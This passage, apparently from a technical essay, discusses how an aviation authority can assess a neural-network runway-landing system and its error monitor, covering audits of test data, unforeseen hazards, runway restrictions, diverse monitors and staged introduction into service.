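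The assessor may struggle to find 368 errors made by a good network without help. Auditing the applicant's own evidence may be more practical, on site if the images cannot leave the applicant's premises. Before the final test, the applicant can give the assessor a cryptographic hash of the test data and the monitor, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The assessor can later use it to confirm that the applicant did not swap images or adjust the threshold after seeing the results.

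A hash does not show that the labels are right. If the monitor misses a wrong output that someone has marked as correct, the error is counted in neither *e* nor *m*. To check the labels, the assessor can draw a random sample of records, relabel the images and rerun the monitor on them. By the same calculation as for misses, if 5% of the records are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample should include approaches that the applicant classed as normal, since hidden errors would be among those.

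An audit of this kind can confirm that the applicant measured honestly. The assessor also has to judge whether the data represent the conditions the aircraft will operate in, which requires knowing which runways and cameras it will use and what weather it will fly in.

### Hazards that no test includes

All these calculations assume that the errors in the test come from the same conditions as those in service. Engineers can't sample a hazard that nobody has thought of, so 368 successes don't measure the monitor's miss rate on it, and a larger sample from the same conditions wouldn't either. Engineers can only limit how much depends on such hazards.

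Salay and colleagues reserve part of the risk budget for hazards missing from the list. For cars, they suggest 0.6%, because a US catalogue of crash scenarios covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. This figure assumes that automated cars crash in the same ways as human drivers. A landing network can make mistakes that no pilot would make, and there is no comparable catalogue of those.

Restricting operations is more convincing. Salvi and colleagues excluded two groups of conditions in which their network was unreliable, including dark images of city streets on clear nights. A landing system can go further because runways have fixed locations. An operator can photograph every runway on an approved list and forbid the system everywhere else. If the test approaches match the mix of runways in service, approaches to the same runway on different days can also count as separate cases,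 because the claim no longer covers runways outside the test. The restriction does not exclude fresh snow, new markings or construction work on a listed runway.

A second monitor of a different kind may catch what the first one misses. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) gives the example of comparing distances from a laser scanner with those from a stereo camera. If two monitors each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, 3.7% do. The correlation is unknown for an unknown hazard, so the engineer should prefer monitors with different sensors and claim less benefit than independence would give.

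Evidence about how the network reaches its answers could also help. Valentin and colleagues propose that a safety case should at least show that the network separates a scene's content from its visual style and relies mostly on the content. Such evidence would suggest that an unfamiliar texture is less likely to cause a failure, but it would not help with the parallel runways discussed earlier.

Finally, the authority can extend the system's role in stages. At first the system records its guidance and alarms without showing them to the pilot. Next it advises pilots in clear weather, when they can see the runway themselves. It operates in worse conditions or with less supervision only after it has built a good record. Unforeseen hazards can then appear while a mistake is still harmless.

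A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 500 approaches a year would take six years to complete 300,000 approaches, enough to support a limit of one undetected error per 100,000 approaches if none occurs. If the operator retrains the network in the meantime, the earlier approaches no longer count in full. Autonomous landing has a limit of one in a billion, which would take the same fleet 60,000 years to support. Experience in service can therefore justify an advisory display, but an aircraft that lands itself also needs safeguards that do not depend on the network or its monitor.
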